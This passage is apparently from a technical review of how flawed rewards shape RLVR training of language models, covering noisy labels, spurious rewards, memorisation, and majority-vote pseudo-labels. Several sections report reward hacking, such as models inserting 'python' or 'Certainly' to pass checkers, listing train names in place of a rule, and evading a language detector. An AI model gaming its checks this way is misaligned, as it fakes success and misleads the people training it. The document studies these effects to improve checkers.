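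On a reversed question, every wrong answer received the reward and every correct one did not. J was therefore −1 on 40% of the questions and 1 on the rest, averaging 0.2. A policy with separate logits for each question would have learned wrong answers to 40% of them. The test score rose anyway, probably because correct solutions to different questions share methods, while wrong answers can result from many unrelated mistakes. Shared weights may therefore have helped here, even if they hurt in the Python run with negative J.

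When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for half the questions, so that the average J was zero, the model didn't learn. The improvement therefore depended on rewards that were right more often than wrong, even though the starting score of 4.8% suggests that training may have mostly taught the model how to present its answers.

Tolerance of reward errors also depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the reward was reversed on 30% of the questions, although the average J was 0.4, a value at which the theory predicts only slower learning.

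The effect of errors also depends on whether they affect whole groups or single answers. In another study covered by *Checking the Checkers*, Plesner and colleagues found that reversing the rewards of up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the error-free run, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Based on J alone, the individual reversals should have done less harm, since their J is 0.8 and the average J for the group reversals can be as low as 0.7.

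GRPO's division by σ may explain this. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, reversing every reward in the group still leaves the rewards equal, so there is no update. If each reward instead has an independent 10% chance of reversal, at least one changes in 57% of such groups. When exactly one changes, that wrong answer gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. These errors don't favour any particular wrong answer, but they make the updates much noisier.

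El Mansouri and colleagues found much more variable effects in the same kind of test, with independent reversals lowering scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model. According to *Checking the Checkers*, they trained for a fixed number of passes with a KL penalty and without clipping, and restoring clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points. In theory, a fixed budget and a KL penalty are the two conditions under which noise should lower the final score. The unusual set-up may also partly explain the size of the largest drops.

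Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe a noisy verifier with the same two error rates and derive corrections for when those rates are known. In their measurements on MATH-500, as reported in *Checking the Checkers*, a rule-based checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, so J was about 0.90. A language model acting as the verifier had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, so J was about 0.50. Both values are well above zero, so the policy would still learn if the errors were random. If 80% of its answers were wrong, the rule-based checker would then keep 93% of the gap that a perfect verifier gives, and the language model 40%.

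However, a positive J doesn't imply anything about performance on other tasks. In one of Cai and colleagues' experiments, training Llama-3.2-3B with uncorrected noise in the reward reduced its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, from 73.9% to 43.9%. Some of the noise they studied depended on the format of the answer, so random errors may not have caused the drop. The theory wouldn't have predicted it in either case, because w only measures answers to the training problems.

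### Rewards that contain no information

A reward decided by coin toss goes to half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones, so J is zero. In the Python experiment, the resulting change was 0.6 points. But in *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) report that GRPO with random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with extra training on mathematics, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

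*Spurious Rewards* argues that clipping favours answers that the model was already likely to give, even when the reward is noise. One example is what the paper calls code reasoning, in which the model works through a problem by writing Python but never runs it. The share of answers using code reasoning rose from 65% before training to over 90% after training with spurious rewards. The paper's conference page adds that code reasoning is associated with better results in these models, so making it more common can raise scores without teaching the model anything new.

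The mode that grew in this case was useful. But the reward did not distinguish useful modes from harmful ones, so the same process could strengthen a harmful habit that was already common. The gains often did not carry over to Llama and OLMo models. *Checking the Checkers* notes that some of these models got worse, and that even Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release.

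The shift to code can't account for the whole 21.4-point gain. If code answers went from 65% to 90% of the total and neither style became more accurate, the code answers would have to be 86 percentage points more accurate than the others to produce that gain. Even a shift to 100% would require a 61-point difference. Something else must also have improved, either within the code answers or in how the model responded to the prompt. Shao and colleagues present code reasoning as a case study of one amplified habit, which is easier to defend than treating it as the full cause.

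### Memorised answers

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the gains came from test problems Qwen had already seen. They gave models the first part of a problem and checked whether they could reproduce the rest word for word. In one example, given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of the original question, which asks whether 2^24 is a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7. Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question.

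These are the rates of exact completion when the models got the first 60% of each problem:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench. Skill at guessing what a mathematics question will ask does not easily explain Qwen's ability to complete problems, because that ability disappears on the newer sets. The evidence that Qwen had memorised much of MATH-500 is strong.

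It is harder to establish whether memory caused the gain from random rewards. Wu and colleagues built RandomCalculation, a test of randomly generated arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen before. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions with five calculation steps, and separately on 700 with ten. The correct reward depended on how close the model's answer was to the true value, because exact matches on long decimals were too rare to learn from.

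With this reward, performance improved steadily and passed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable, and any gains were marginal and gradually disappeared as the number of steps in each expression rose from five to ten. With inverted rewards, performance collapsed quickly, as it did in the Python run with negative J.

Wu and colleagues conclude that this rules out Qwen's mathematical strength as the explanation and implies contamination. That seems too strong, because the two tests differ in more than whether the model had seen them. Choosing a good method can help on MATH-500 problems, and a model may have a good method that it doesn't always use. A long arithmetic expression mostly requires careful calculation, so there may be no better habit for random rewards to strengthen. Mathematical strength and contamination would then both predict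 what Wu and colleagues saw.

They also found that, before reinforcement learning, the Qwen base models did much worse when the prompt used the official chat template, a fixed layout for conversations that was not part of their initial training. Much of the apparent gain in Qwen2.5-Math-7B only brought it up to the score it could already reach without the template. Some of the benefit of random rewards may therefore come from overcoming an unsuitable prompt.

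Like Shao and colleagues, Wu and colleagues blame clipping, which doesn't limit increases in the probability of tokens that are already very likely. Wu and colleagues think the tokens that benefit belong to memorised answers, while Shao and colleagues emphasise the habit of writing code. A model could easily have both memorised answers and this habit. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also favours the memorisation account, hypothesising that spurious rewards make the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

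Results with incorrect labels are even harder to reconcile with the theory based on J. Wu and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B only when its answer matched a wrong answer that had won a majority vote among its own samples. A correct answer could never earn the reward, yet accuracy on MATH-500 rose noticeably. The reward was presumably reinforcing the layout or method of the wrong answers, which also worked on other problems. J describes what happens to correct and wrong answers on one problem, so it can leave out what the policy learns from them about other problems.

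### The replies about clipping and other models

Park and colleagues suggest that the gains are a predictable result of the entropy loss that clipping causes under random rewards. But Llama and OLMo models also lost entropy and did not improve as much as Qwen, so entropy loss alone does not seem enough to explain the gains. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, agree that clipping makes the model more deterministic under spurious rewards, but they also find that reducing entropy is not sufficient for improvement.

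Chen and colleagues also argue that the gains don't require contamination, because the training questions in *Exploration vs Exploitation* come from a collection that isn't among the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math's training data. This answers only part of the objection, since Wu and colleagues are mainly concerned about the test set. A model can retrieve a memorised MATH-500 answer whichever questions are used in reinforcement learning.

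*Checking the Checkers* lists a third explanation, that the gains reflect the strength of the model. Supporters of this explanation argue that the clipping bias is too small to provide a useful signal, and report gains in models outside the Qwen family. The survey leaves the cause open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping settings and models.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested another model family, training a checkpoint of OLMo 2 for 500 steps with coin-toss rewards on prompts in which the question was a string of random tokens. When the prompt kept an instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line, accuracy on real held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The result was very different when the prompt contained only the random tokens. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

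Neither the reward nor the questions could have taught the model any mathematics in that experiment. The instruction must have drawn out a way of answering that the model already had, and the updates then made it more common. This weakens the claim that only Qwen benefits from random rewards. Memory could still have played a role, since the held-out problems may have been in the training data. Still, the gain of 48 points from meaningless questions shows that a model's starting score can greatly understate what it can already do.

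For the same reason, a large gain under a noisy reward doesn't prove that the policy learned from the reward. Shao and colleagues recommend testing several model families and including runs with spurious rewards as controls. Lv and colleagues had such a control in their run with half the questions reversed. The policy failed to learn in that run, which makes their result with 40% reversed more convincing than its high score on a contaminated benchmark would be alone.

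## Systematic errors in checkers and answer keys

Unlike a random error, a systematic error depends on what an answer contains, so a policy can learn to trigger or avoid it. Such errors can therefore become far more or less common within a hundred training steps.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on decimal sums of three to six terms. A program can check these sums exactly, so the researchers could add one flaw to a perfect checker and still track true accuracy. They trained with DAPO for 500 steps, drawing four rollouts per question. With the perfect checker, both models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

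These are the accuracies on 500 new questions after training:

| Flaw in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
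| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false negatives delayed training. In the format experiment, the checker rejected correct answers that contained the usual LaTeX marker for a displayed formula. The models first stopped using the marker and then learned the arithmetic almost as well as before. Egashira and colleagues also describe the effect of random errors as a delay, but OLMo finished 13.5 points below the clean run when the checker rejected half its correct answers. Their description assumes that more training would have closed this gap.

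With a tolerance of 10%, the checker was accepting nearly all of the models' wrong answers by about step 50. In most groups, every answer then earned full reward, so those groups produced no update. Learning almost stopped while many answers were still wrong.

The keyword "Certainly" also produced a plateau, while "python", with its invented program output, led to a collapse.

The two keywords also differed in how much extra attempts helped. After training with "Certainly", Qwen was less reliable than after clean training, but it still solved 90.0% of the questions within 16 attempts, compared with 91.0% for the clean model. After training with "python", it solved only 4.0% within 16 attempts, down from 86.2% before training.

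The pattern held across three random seeds and two other training algorithms, apart from a slight late decline in one of the tolerance runs. It also appeared in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

### Why J does not predict the collapse

Rad and colleagues' theory of random errors predicts a collapse when J is negative. The "python" checker never rejected a correct answer, so its J was 1 − FP, which can't be negative. J reaches zero only if the checker accepts every wrong answer, and even then the theory predicts drift rather than the observed fall from 20% to 0.6%.

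J can be high even at the start of such a run. Suppose 10% of rollouts contain the trigger, meaning the feature that causes a false positive, and all of these are wrong. The other 90% attempt the arithmetic, and 20% of those are right. Wrong answers then make up 82% of rollouts, and the checker accepts 10 out of every 82 of them, or 12%. J is therefore 0.88, and random errors at that level would barely slow learning.

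The trouble is that J is an average over all wrong answers, and the policy can move towards the ones that pass. Comparing the average reward of each behaviour gives a better prediction:

| Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Average reward | Difference from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest arithmetic | 0.90 | 0.2 | −0.08 |
| Trigger | 0.10 | 1 | +0.72 |

The mean reward is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28. Doing the arithmetic earns 0.2, which is below this mean, so training penalises it on average, even though it is the only behaviour that produces right answers.

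Correct sums still earn reward. With a reward standard deviation of 0.449, every accepted answer gets an advantage of +1.60, whether it is correct or only contains the trigger, and every rejected answer gets −0.62. Training therefore makes genuine attempts at the sum more accurate but also rarer. The trigger comes to dominate if the policy learns to use it faster than it learns arithmetic. That seems likely for "python", since a code block earns the reward on every question, while accurate addition takes longer to learn.

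The trigger takes over more slowly when honest accuracy starts higher. Under the ordinary softmax update with η = 1, it would pass 50% of rollouts in about nine steps if honest accuracy stayed at 20%, but would take about 67 steps if honest accuracy were already 90%.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive the condition under which reward rises while accuracy falls, for a checker that never rejects a correct answer. Accepting more answers raises accuracy, while a larger share of wrong answers among those accepted lowers it. Accuracy falls when the second effect is larger than the first.

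In the example above, the checker accepts 28% of answers, and 36% of those are wrong. If acceptance rose to 40%, accuracy would rise from 18% to 20% if half of the accepted answers were wrong, but fall to 16% if 60% were wrong. The logged reward would be 0.40 in both cases. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor can reliably detect whether accepted answers include wrong ones if its only evidence about correctness is the checker's verdicts. A person who reads the answers can do better, but only by using outside knowledge, such as the fact that the model never ran the program.

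Two more experiments by Egashira and colleagues show that J can rank checkers in the wrong order. One checker rejected every answer that a language detector classified as English. It initially rejected nearly all correct answers, so J started close to zero. Both models still learned the task after a long delay. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that kept the detector from classifying its answers as English.

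This recovery was possible because the models could find a form of correct answer that the checker accepted. If a checker rejected every answer to a whole class of questions, training on those questions would teach the model nothing.

In the other experiment, the researchers halved the tolerance interval and placed it entirely on one side of the true value. The new checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, so its J was higher. But the outcome was worse than with the wider, symmetric interval, especially for OLMo.

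Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided interval pushed the models to overestimate or underestimate. Suppose the true answer is 80. If the checker accepts 72 to 88, the safest target is 80, because small errors in either direction still pass. If it accepts only 80 to 88, the safest target is 84, because a model aiming for 80 gets no reward if its answer is slightly low.

### Which triggers take over

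Egashira and colleagues use conditional advantage to explain why "Certainly" and "python" had such different effects. It is the average true advantage of the answers that contain a trigger t:

C(t) = (1/|S_t|) Σ A*(y_i)

S_t is the set of sampled answers containing t, and A* is the advantage that a perfect verifier would assign. In a group of eight with two correct answers, each correct answer has a true advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. In that group, a phrase that appears in one correct and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of +0.58, while one that appears only in wrong answers has −0.58.

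The researchers measured this for three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained OLMo model's answers. They chose about 60 phrases and trained a separate model for each, with a checker that accepted any answer containing the phrase. Four of the phrases illustrate the pattern:

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
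| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases that appeared alongside correct work produced plateaus whether they were common or rare. The model could use them while still doing the sum, as it could with "Certainly". Common phrases that appeared alongside poor work caused a collapse. In the "reason step by" run, for example, the model repeated the prompt instead of answering. Rare phrases of this kind tended to disappear and do little harm.

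These results show a tendency but don't establish a precise boundary, because each phrase had only one run and 18 of the runs ended before the planned 300 steps.

The phrase "let me verify" disappeared even though the checker gave full reward to every answer that contained it. Egashira and colleagues attribute this to the true reward not reinforcing the phrase, but the models were training on the flawed reward. The factor p_i from the softmax update suggests a different reason. Correct answers without the phrase also earned full reward and were more common at the start, so they gained more from each update. Once nearly every answer is correct, the phrase brings no extra reward.

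Expected reward also explains the results when the checker accepted the trigger only some of the time. A model can't earn more by solving the arithmetic correctly than by using a trigger that always works, but it can eventually earn more if the trigger works only half the time. When the checker accepted "python" 80% of the time, Qwen at first headed for collapse but began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, neither model exploited the keyword, and training was only slightly slower than with a perfect checker.

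*Checking the Checkers* attributes the 50% result to a conditional advantage that was too low. That can't be the reason, because conditional advantage depends on the true reward and doesn't change when the checker accepts a trigger less often. Conditional advantage helps predict whether a trigger will displace good work, but the prediction also depends on how much reward the trigger earns.

The same checker flaw can ruin one model and have no effect on another. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so it learned as if the checker had no flaw.

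### Errors that many questions share

The word "python" worked on every question, but many real errors affect only one. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested whether this difference matters using 64 single-digit multiplication problems and a very small transformer. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct product and one wrong number. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong number while keeping the number of errors constant.

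Before training, about 12.8% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. When a different wrong number was accepted for each problem, training reduced this share to 2.5%, and accuracy reached 97.4%. When the same wrong number was accepted for all 64 problems, 16.0% of accepted answers were wrong after training, and accuracy was 84.0%.

Shared weights explain the difference. Suppose the checker accepts 11 on only one problem. The model is penalized whenever it writes 11 on another problem. Because the same weights produce every answer, the penalty also makes 11 less likely on the problem where it would pass. If the checker accepts 11 on every problem, the model is never penalized for writing it. When the researchers gave each problem its own parameters, the effect disappeared.

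The evidence that training suppresses isolated errors is stronger than the evidence that it amplifies universal ones. In the runs with one universal wrong number, the wrong share averaged 16.0%, but this average depended heavily on a single seed that reached 56%. The median was 11%, slightly below the starting level. At a learning rate three times higher, though, the wrong share grew in all ten seeds, by an average of 60 percentage points.

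Li and colleagues also found that two repairs to the checker could remove the same number of errors but lead to accuracies up to 38 points apart. An audit therefore has to count the checker's errors and also find out whether the model repeats a mistake that the checker accepts on many questions.

### Wrong answer keys

A checker can compare answers perfectly and still reward mistakes if the answer key is wrong. Shao and colleagues reported large gains from training on keys that were supposedly all incorrect. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found that many of those keys were right.

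The keys were answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a checker had marked wrong. Zhu and Kang inspected 20 of them and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the original key listed only one, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent form. They used GPT-5 Pro to list all valid answers, then used software, a language model and hand checks of samples to find and remove "wrong" keys that matched one. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems.

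After training on these problems with wrong keys, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was less accurate than the same model trained on correct keys, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC. It did no better than when it was rewarded just for putting an answer in a box.

After training on wrong answer keys, the model did slightly better than before when it had one attempt per problem. The damage was clearer with several attempts, where it scored up to 6.1 points lower than before training. The training had reduced the range of problems it could solve.

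During training, the average reward was 149% higher on wrong keys than on correct ones. This makes sense because the wrong keys came from the model's own mistakes. Suppose the model gives the correct answer to a question 10% of the time and a particular wrong answer 30% of the time. If the key contains that wrong answer, the average reward is three times what it would be with the correct key. A group of 16 rollouts also has a 99.7% chance of containing a rewarded answer, compared with 81% under the correct key.

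With a separate logit for each answer, the first expected update raises the rewarded answer's logit in proportion to p(1 − p). This is 0.21 for the common mistake and 0.09 for the correct answer, so the policy learns the mistake more than twice as fast. It can do so by repeating an existing error more often, without discovering a new method.

J does predict the direction of learning on such a question. The checker accepts none of the correct answers and a third of the wrong ones, so J is −0.33. But test accuracy did not collapse, perhaps because the policy still learned a useful layout or method, as in Wu and colleagues' run with incorrect labels.

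Entropy fell faster with wrong keys than with correct ones and was 9% lower on average. Zhu and Kang call this a premature collapse and describe a loop in which the model becomes more confident in its existing mistakes. A 9% difference is modest, and the changes in the answers are more convincing evidence that the model was reasoning less. On AIME, the average answer was 932 tokens long, compared with 1,343 after training on correct keys. Average accuracy across the benchmarks peaked at around step 200 and then declined, while the model trained on correct keys improved until about step 600.

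Keys made of random numbers did far more harm, leaving accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. A random number rarely matches anything the model would write, so most groups produce no update. When one of 16 answers matches, it gets an advantage of +3.87, the largest possible in a group of that size. The model may have learned mostly from these chance matches, although Zhu and Kang don't test this explanation.

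Human mistakes in an answer key can also lower a model's accuracy. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found errors in 372 of them. They trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on both the original and the corrected examples. Models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate. These errors did not come from the models being trained, so errors in a key can lower accuracy even when they don't match a model's own mistakes.

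### What mathematical checkers get wrong

Real mathematical checkers make many of the errors that the arithmetic experiments imitated. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four widely used checkers by rewriting reference answers without changing their meaning. For example, if the reference was ½, a checker should also accept ½ followed by a full stop. Any rejection was therefore a false negative, and no person had to judge it.

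The four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent answers they were supposed to handle. Two of them were configurations of the same library but disagreed on 49.9% of the cases. For one of these configurations, 93.0% of failures involved only spaces, line breaks or punctuation.

These false negatives resemble the format error that delayed training in the arithmetic experiments. A policy can learn to leave out a full stop, so it may get past that error quickly. But *Checking the Checkers* reports a study by Xu and colleagues in which natural false negatives both slowed learning and lowered the final score. The model reached 51.8%, compared with 54.5% when the researchers repaired the errors.

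Xin also found a systematic false positive. One checker accepted any numerical answer within 0.01% of the reference, so it accepted every answer that was off by one, but only when the reference was 10,000 or more. For example, it accepted 10,001 when the reference was 10,000.

The checker accepted 16.0% of all the off-by-one answers. It accepted none of them when the reference was a smaller number and all of them when it was a larger one, so a test on smaller numbers alone would have found no such errors.

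Xin did no training, so the effect on a policy is uncertain. A tolerance of 0.01% is much harder to exploit than a keyword because the answer must be almost right. Egashira and colleagues' instruction-tuned Qwen model plateaued at the same tolerance, whereas looser tolerances made it collapse. However, all of their problems were decimal sums, where a policy can exploit the tolerance on every question.

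### Unit tests that accept wrong programs

Unlike mathematical checkers, which tend to reject correct answers, checkers for code tend to accept wrong ones. They run a program on a few inputs, so a wrong program passes if it fails only on inputs they don't test. A 2026 audit by Rajan found that 25% to 28.5% of the tasks it examined in two public benchmarks accepted at least one wrong solution.

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested how such errors affect training. The experiment used 250 short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark, which has about three tests per task. Zhang trained one set of models with these tests and another with about 105 additional tests per task, using GRPO for 400 steps. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, with five seeds for each set of tests. Zhang fixed the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data.

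The weak tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training, but this hardly affected what the models learned. On held-out tasks, models trained with the stronger tests scored 0.20 points higher, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74. The share of rewarded programs that failed the stronger tests barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last.

Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that passed the weak tests but failed the stronger ones, and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong. Most of the others failed for reasons such as a faulty additional test or an invalid input. In 11.9% of the groups that contained a rewarded program, every rewarded program failed the stronger tests, so all of the positive advantage in those groups went to programs that failed them.

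Li and colleagues' experiment suggests that this did not cause a collapse because a program that wrongly passes one task's tests is useless on most other tasks, so the policy had no equivalent of "python" to learn. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs differed from one another. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistakes, and training neither removed them nor made them much more common.

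Training may also have changed the models too little for a problem to develop, since accuracy on held-out MBPP tasks improved by less than 3 points with either set of tests. Zhang found that the errors did not grow when training continued to 800 steps, but makes no claim about larger models or longer runs.

The result might also have been different if the same trick could work on many tasks. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* gives the example of a checker that accepts printed output as evidence that a program works. A policy could exploit that flaw without writing the requested function on any task where it can work out what to print.

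### Listing examples instead of finding the rule

One real checker had a flaw that a model could exploit on every question. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied puzzles in which a model sees descriptions of trains and must find the rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones. For example, a train might be eastbound if it has a red car. The checker tested only whether the output gave each train the right label, so a model could also pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

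To detect this, the researchers renamed the trains and cars and checked the same output again. A rule about red cars still worked, but a list that included "train0" failed because no train had that name any more.

They then trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the original checker and the other by the renaming test. In the first run, the two scores stayed close until about step 250. After that, the original checker's score kept rising while the score after renaming levelled off, and by the end they were 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. In the second run, the two scores stayed close throughout. Only the reward differed between the runs, so this is good evidence that the flaw caused the listing, although there was only one run of each kind.

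The late start is consistent with lists being rare in the model's original answers. Listing always earned full reward, but the policy could learn this only after it had sampled some lists. The levelling off is a plateau rather than a collapse, because the model kept the rule-finding ability it had already gained.

Helff and colleagues also tested released models on 1,000 puzzles of increasing difficulty. On the hardest 250, GPT-5 nano passed the original checker with a list or similar shortcut 184 times and found a valid rule for 3%. GPT-5 found a valid rule for 50% and used a shortcut once. This fits the comparison of average rewards, because listing has the greatest advantage over trying to find a valid rule when such attempts usually fail. Some of the shortcuts were harder to spot because the models wrote them as rules that contained the names of individual cars.

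The researchers found no shortcuts in models that they believed had not received RLVR, and concluded that the behaviour was specific to RLVR-trained models. But two Olmo models trained with RLVR also used no shortcuts, and OpenAI has not published enough about its training to confirm which of its models received RLVR. A comparison within the Olmo family is more informative. Olmo-3 32B used no shortcuts, while Olmo-3.1 32B, which was trained with RLVR for longer, used 13 in 1,000 puzzles.

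## Majority voting as a reward: how a wrong consensus reinforces itself

In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the wrong answer keys came from the model's own mistakes but stayed the same throughout training. A model can also generate a new key at every step. It answers each question many times, and the most common final answer serves as the key, called a pseudo-label. Rollouts that match the pseudo-label get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. After each update, the new policy generates the answers for the next vote.

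Majority voting is attractive as a reward because it doesn't require known answers. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, call this self-rewarded training and apply it to ordinary training questions. Zuo and colleagues (2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which uses the same kind of vote on the test questions themselves, since the method needs only the text of the questions.

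### One question, followed through several votes

Suppose a policy gives one wrong answer on 40% of rollouts and the right answer on 35%, and spreads the other 25% evenly over five more wrong answers. Each rollout changes the leading wrong answer's margin over the right one by +1, −1 or 0. The average change is 0.05 and the variance is 0.75 − 0.05² = 0.7475, so a normal approximation gives the chance that the wrong answer wins:

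| Rollouts | Expected margin | Standard deviation | Chance the wrong answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 59% |
| 64 | 3.2 | 6.9 | 68% |
| 1,024 | 51.2 | 27.7 | 97% |

When the model's most likely answer is wrong, that answer's expected lead in votes grows in proportion to the number of rollouts, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number. Sampling more rollouts therefore makes the wrong answer more likely to win the vote.

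Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for questions with two possible answers. They separate two sources of error. First, a small sample may not reflect the policy's most likely answer, but this error shrinks exponentially as the number of rollouts grows. Second, the most likely answer may itself be wrong, and more sampling can neither fix nor detect that. When they trained a small Qwen model with 16, 32 and 64 rollouts per question, larger votes made training steadier.

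The reward's accuracy on each question also depends on a single vote. If the right answer wins, the reward is perfect, with J = 1. If the leading wrong answer wins, the reward goes to none of the correct rollouts and to 40 of every 65 wrong ones, so J = −0.62.

The table below follows the second case, using the ordinary softmax update with a deliberately large step size of 1 and assuming that the wrong answer keeps winning:

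| Updates | Leading wrong answer | Right answer | Chance the wrong answer wins the next vote of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 59% |
| 1 | 48% | 29% | 82% |
| 2 | 56% | 23% | 95% |
| 5 | 76% | 11% | over 99.9% |

The average reward on this question equals the share of the most common answer, so it rises from 0.40 to 0.76 while accuracy falls from 35% to 11%. Once the wrong answer has more than half of the probability, the right answer can win the vote only by chance in sampling or through updates on other questions.

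If the right answer had won the first vote, it would have led by 43% to 34% after one update. Early luck can therefore matter when updates are large. Real updates are much smaller, so many votes happen before the shares change much, and the wrong answer wins more of them than the right answer does.

### The collapse proposition

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) state the general result as a proposition in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*. Let y* be the policy's most probable answer, and let the reward be 1 for the most common answer in a sample and 0 for the rest. If gradient ascent maximises the usual RLHF objective with this reward, the probability of y* converges to 1, which leads to reward hacking when y* is wrong.

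In the worked example, this requires the vote to pick y*, which is nearly certain with 1,024 rollouts but happens only 59% of the time with 16. It also requires the KL penalty to be absent or negligible, although the paper's version of the RLHF objective includes one. If the wrong answer wins every vote and the penalty has a fixed strength, Korbak and colleagues' formula puts that answer's final share at 64% for β = 1 and 99.99% for β = 0.1. For the weak penalties in common use, convergence to 1 is a good approximation.

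The proposition is about mode dominance, so if y* is right, the same argument predicts that the policy will end up answering that question correctly every time. The argument also treats each question separately, so it doesn't cover cases where training on one question changes the answers to another.

### Why accuracy rises first

A majority vote can be right far more often than a single answer. Suppose a policy gives the right answer 40% of the time and no wrong answer more than 15% of the time. A vote over 64 rollouts then picks the right answer more than 99% of the time, and training can raise accuracy on that question from 40% to nearly 100% without an answer key.

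Training on majority votes can raise accuracy even if many of the votes are wrong. Suppose the policy's most common answer is correct on 60 of 100 questions. The policy answers those 60 correctly 60% of the time and the other 40 correctly 20% of the time, so its accuracy is 44%. If training makes the policy always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 60%, but the policy can no longer solve the other 40 questions.

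Voting did about as well as an answer key in one of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons. They trained three models on the same set of mathematics questions and tested them on MATH-500:

| Model | Before training | Voting (TTRL) | Answer key (GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 47.0% | 51.0% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 76.4% | 78.2% | 78.2% |

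A second explanation for early gains is that most rewards can be correct even when the pseudo-label is wrong. Suppose 10% of rollouts give the right answer, 15% give the same wrong answer, and the other 75% each give a different wrong answer. The answer given by 15% becomes the pseudo-label, but the 75% with different wrong answers still correctly get a reward of zero, so only 25% of rollouts get the wrong reward.

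Those correct zeros don't help the policy answer this question. The right answer gets a zero too, so J is −0.17, and the expected update lowers the right answer's logit more than that of any scattered answer. The benefit has to come through the weights that questions share. If many scattered answers result from careless arithmetic, for instance, penalising them may make the policy more careful on other questions. A rollout with no readable final answer can't match the pseudo-label either, so voting also teaches the policy to finish and properly format its answers.

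Some evidence supports this kind of transfer. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) report in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that incorrect majority votes can still improve reasoning. Such transfer is also consistent with Wu and colleagues' earlier run, in which MATH-500 accuracy rose although only a wrong majority answer could earn the reward.

### The rise and the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues tracked the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B throughout training. They trained it separately on 12,000 questions from the MATH dataset, 17,398 from the DAPO collection, and 919 from past AIME competitions. For each set, they compared training on majority votes with training on the correct answers, measuring average accuracy on three other competition sets. Each step used 16 questions with 32 rollouts each and a weak KL penalty (coefficient 0.001).

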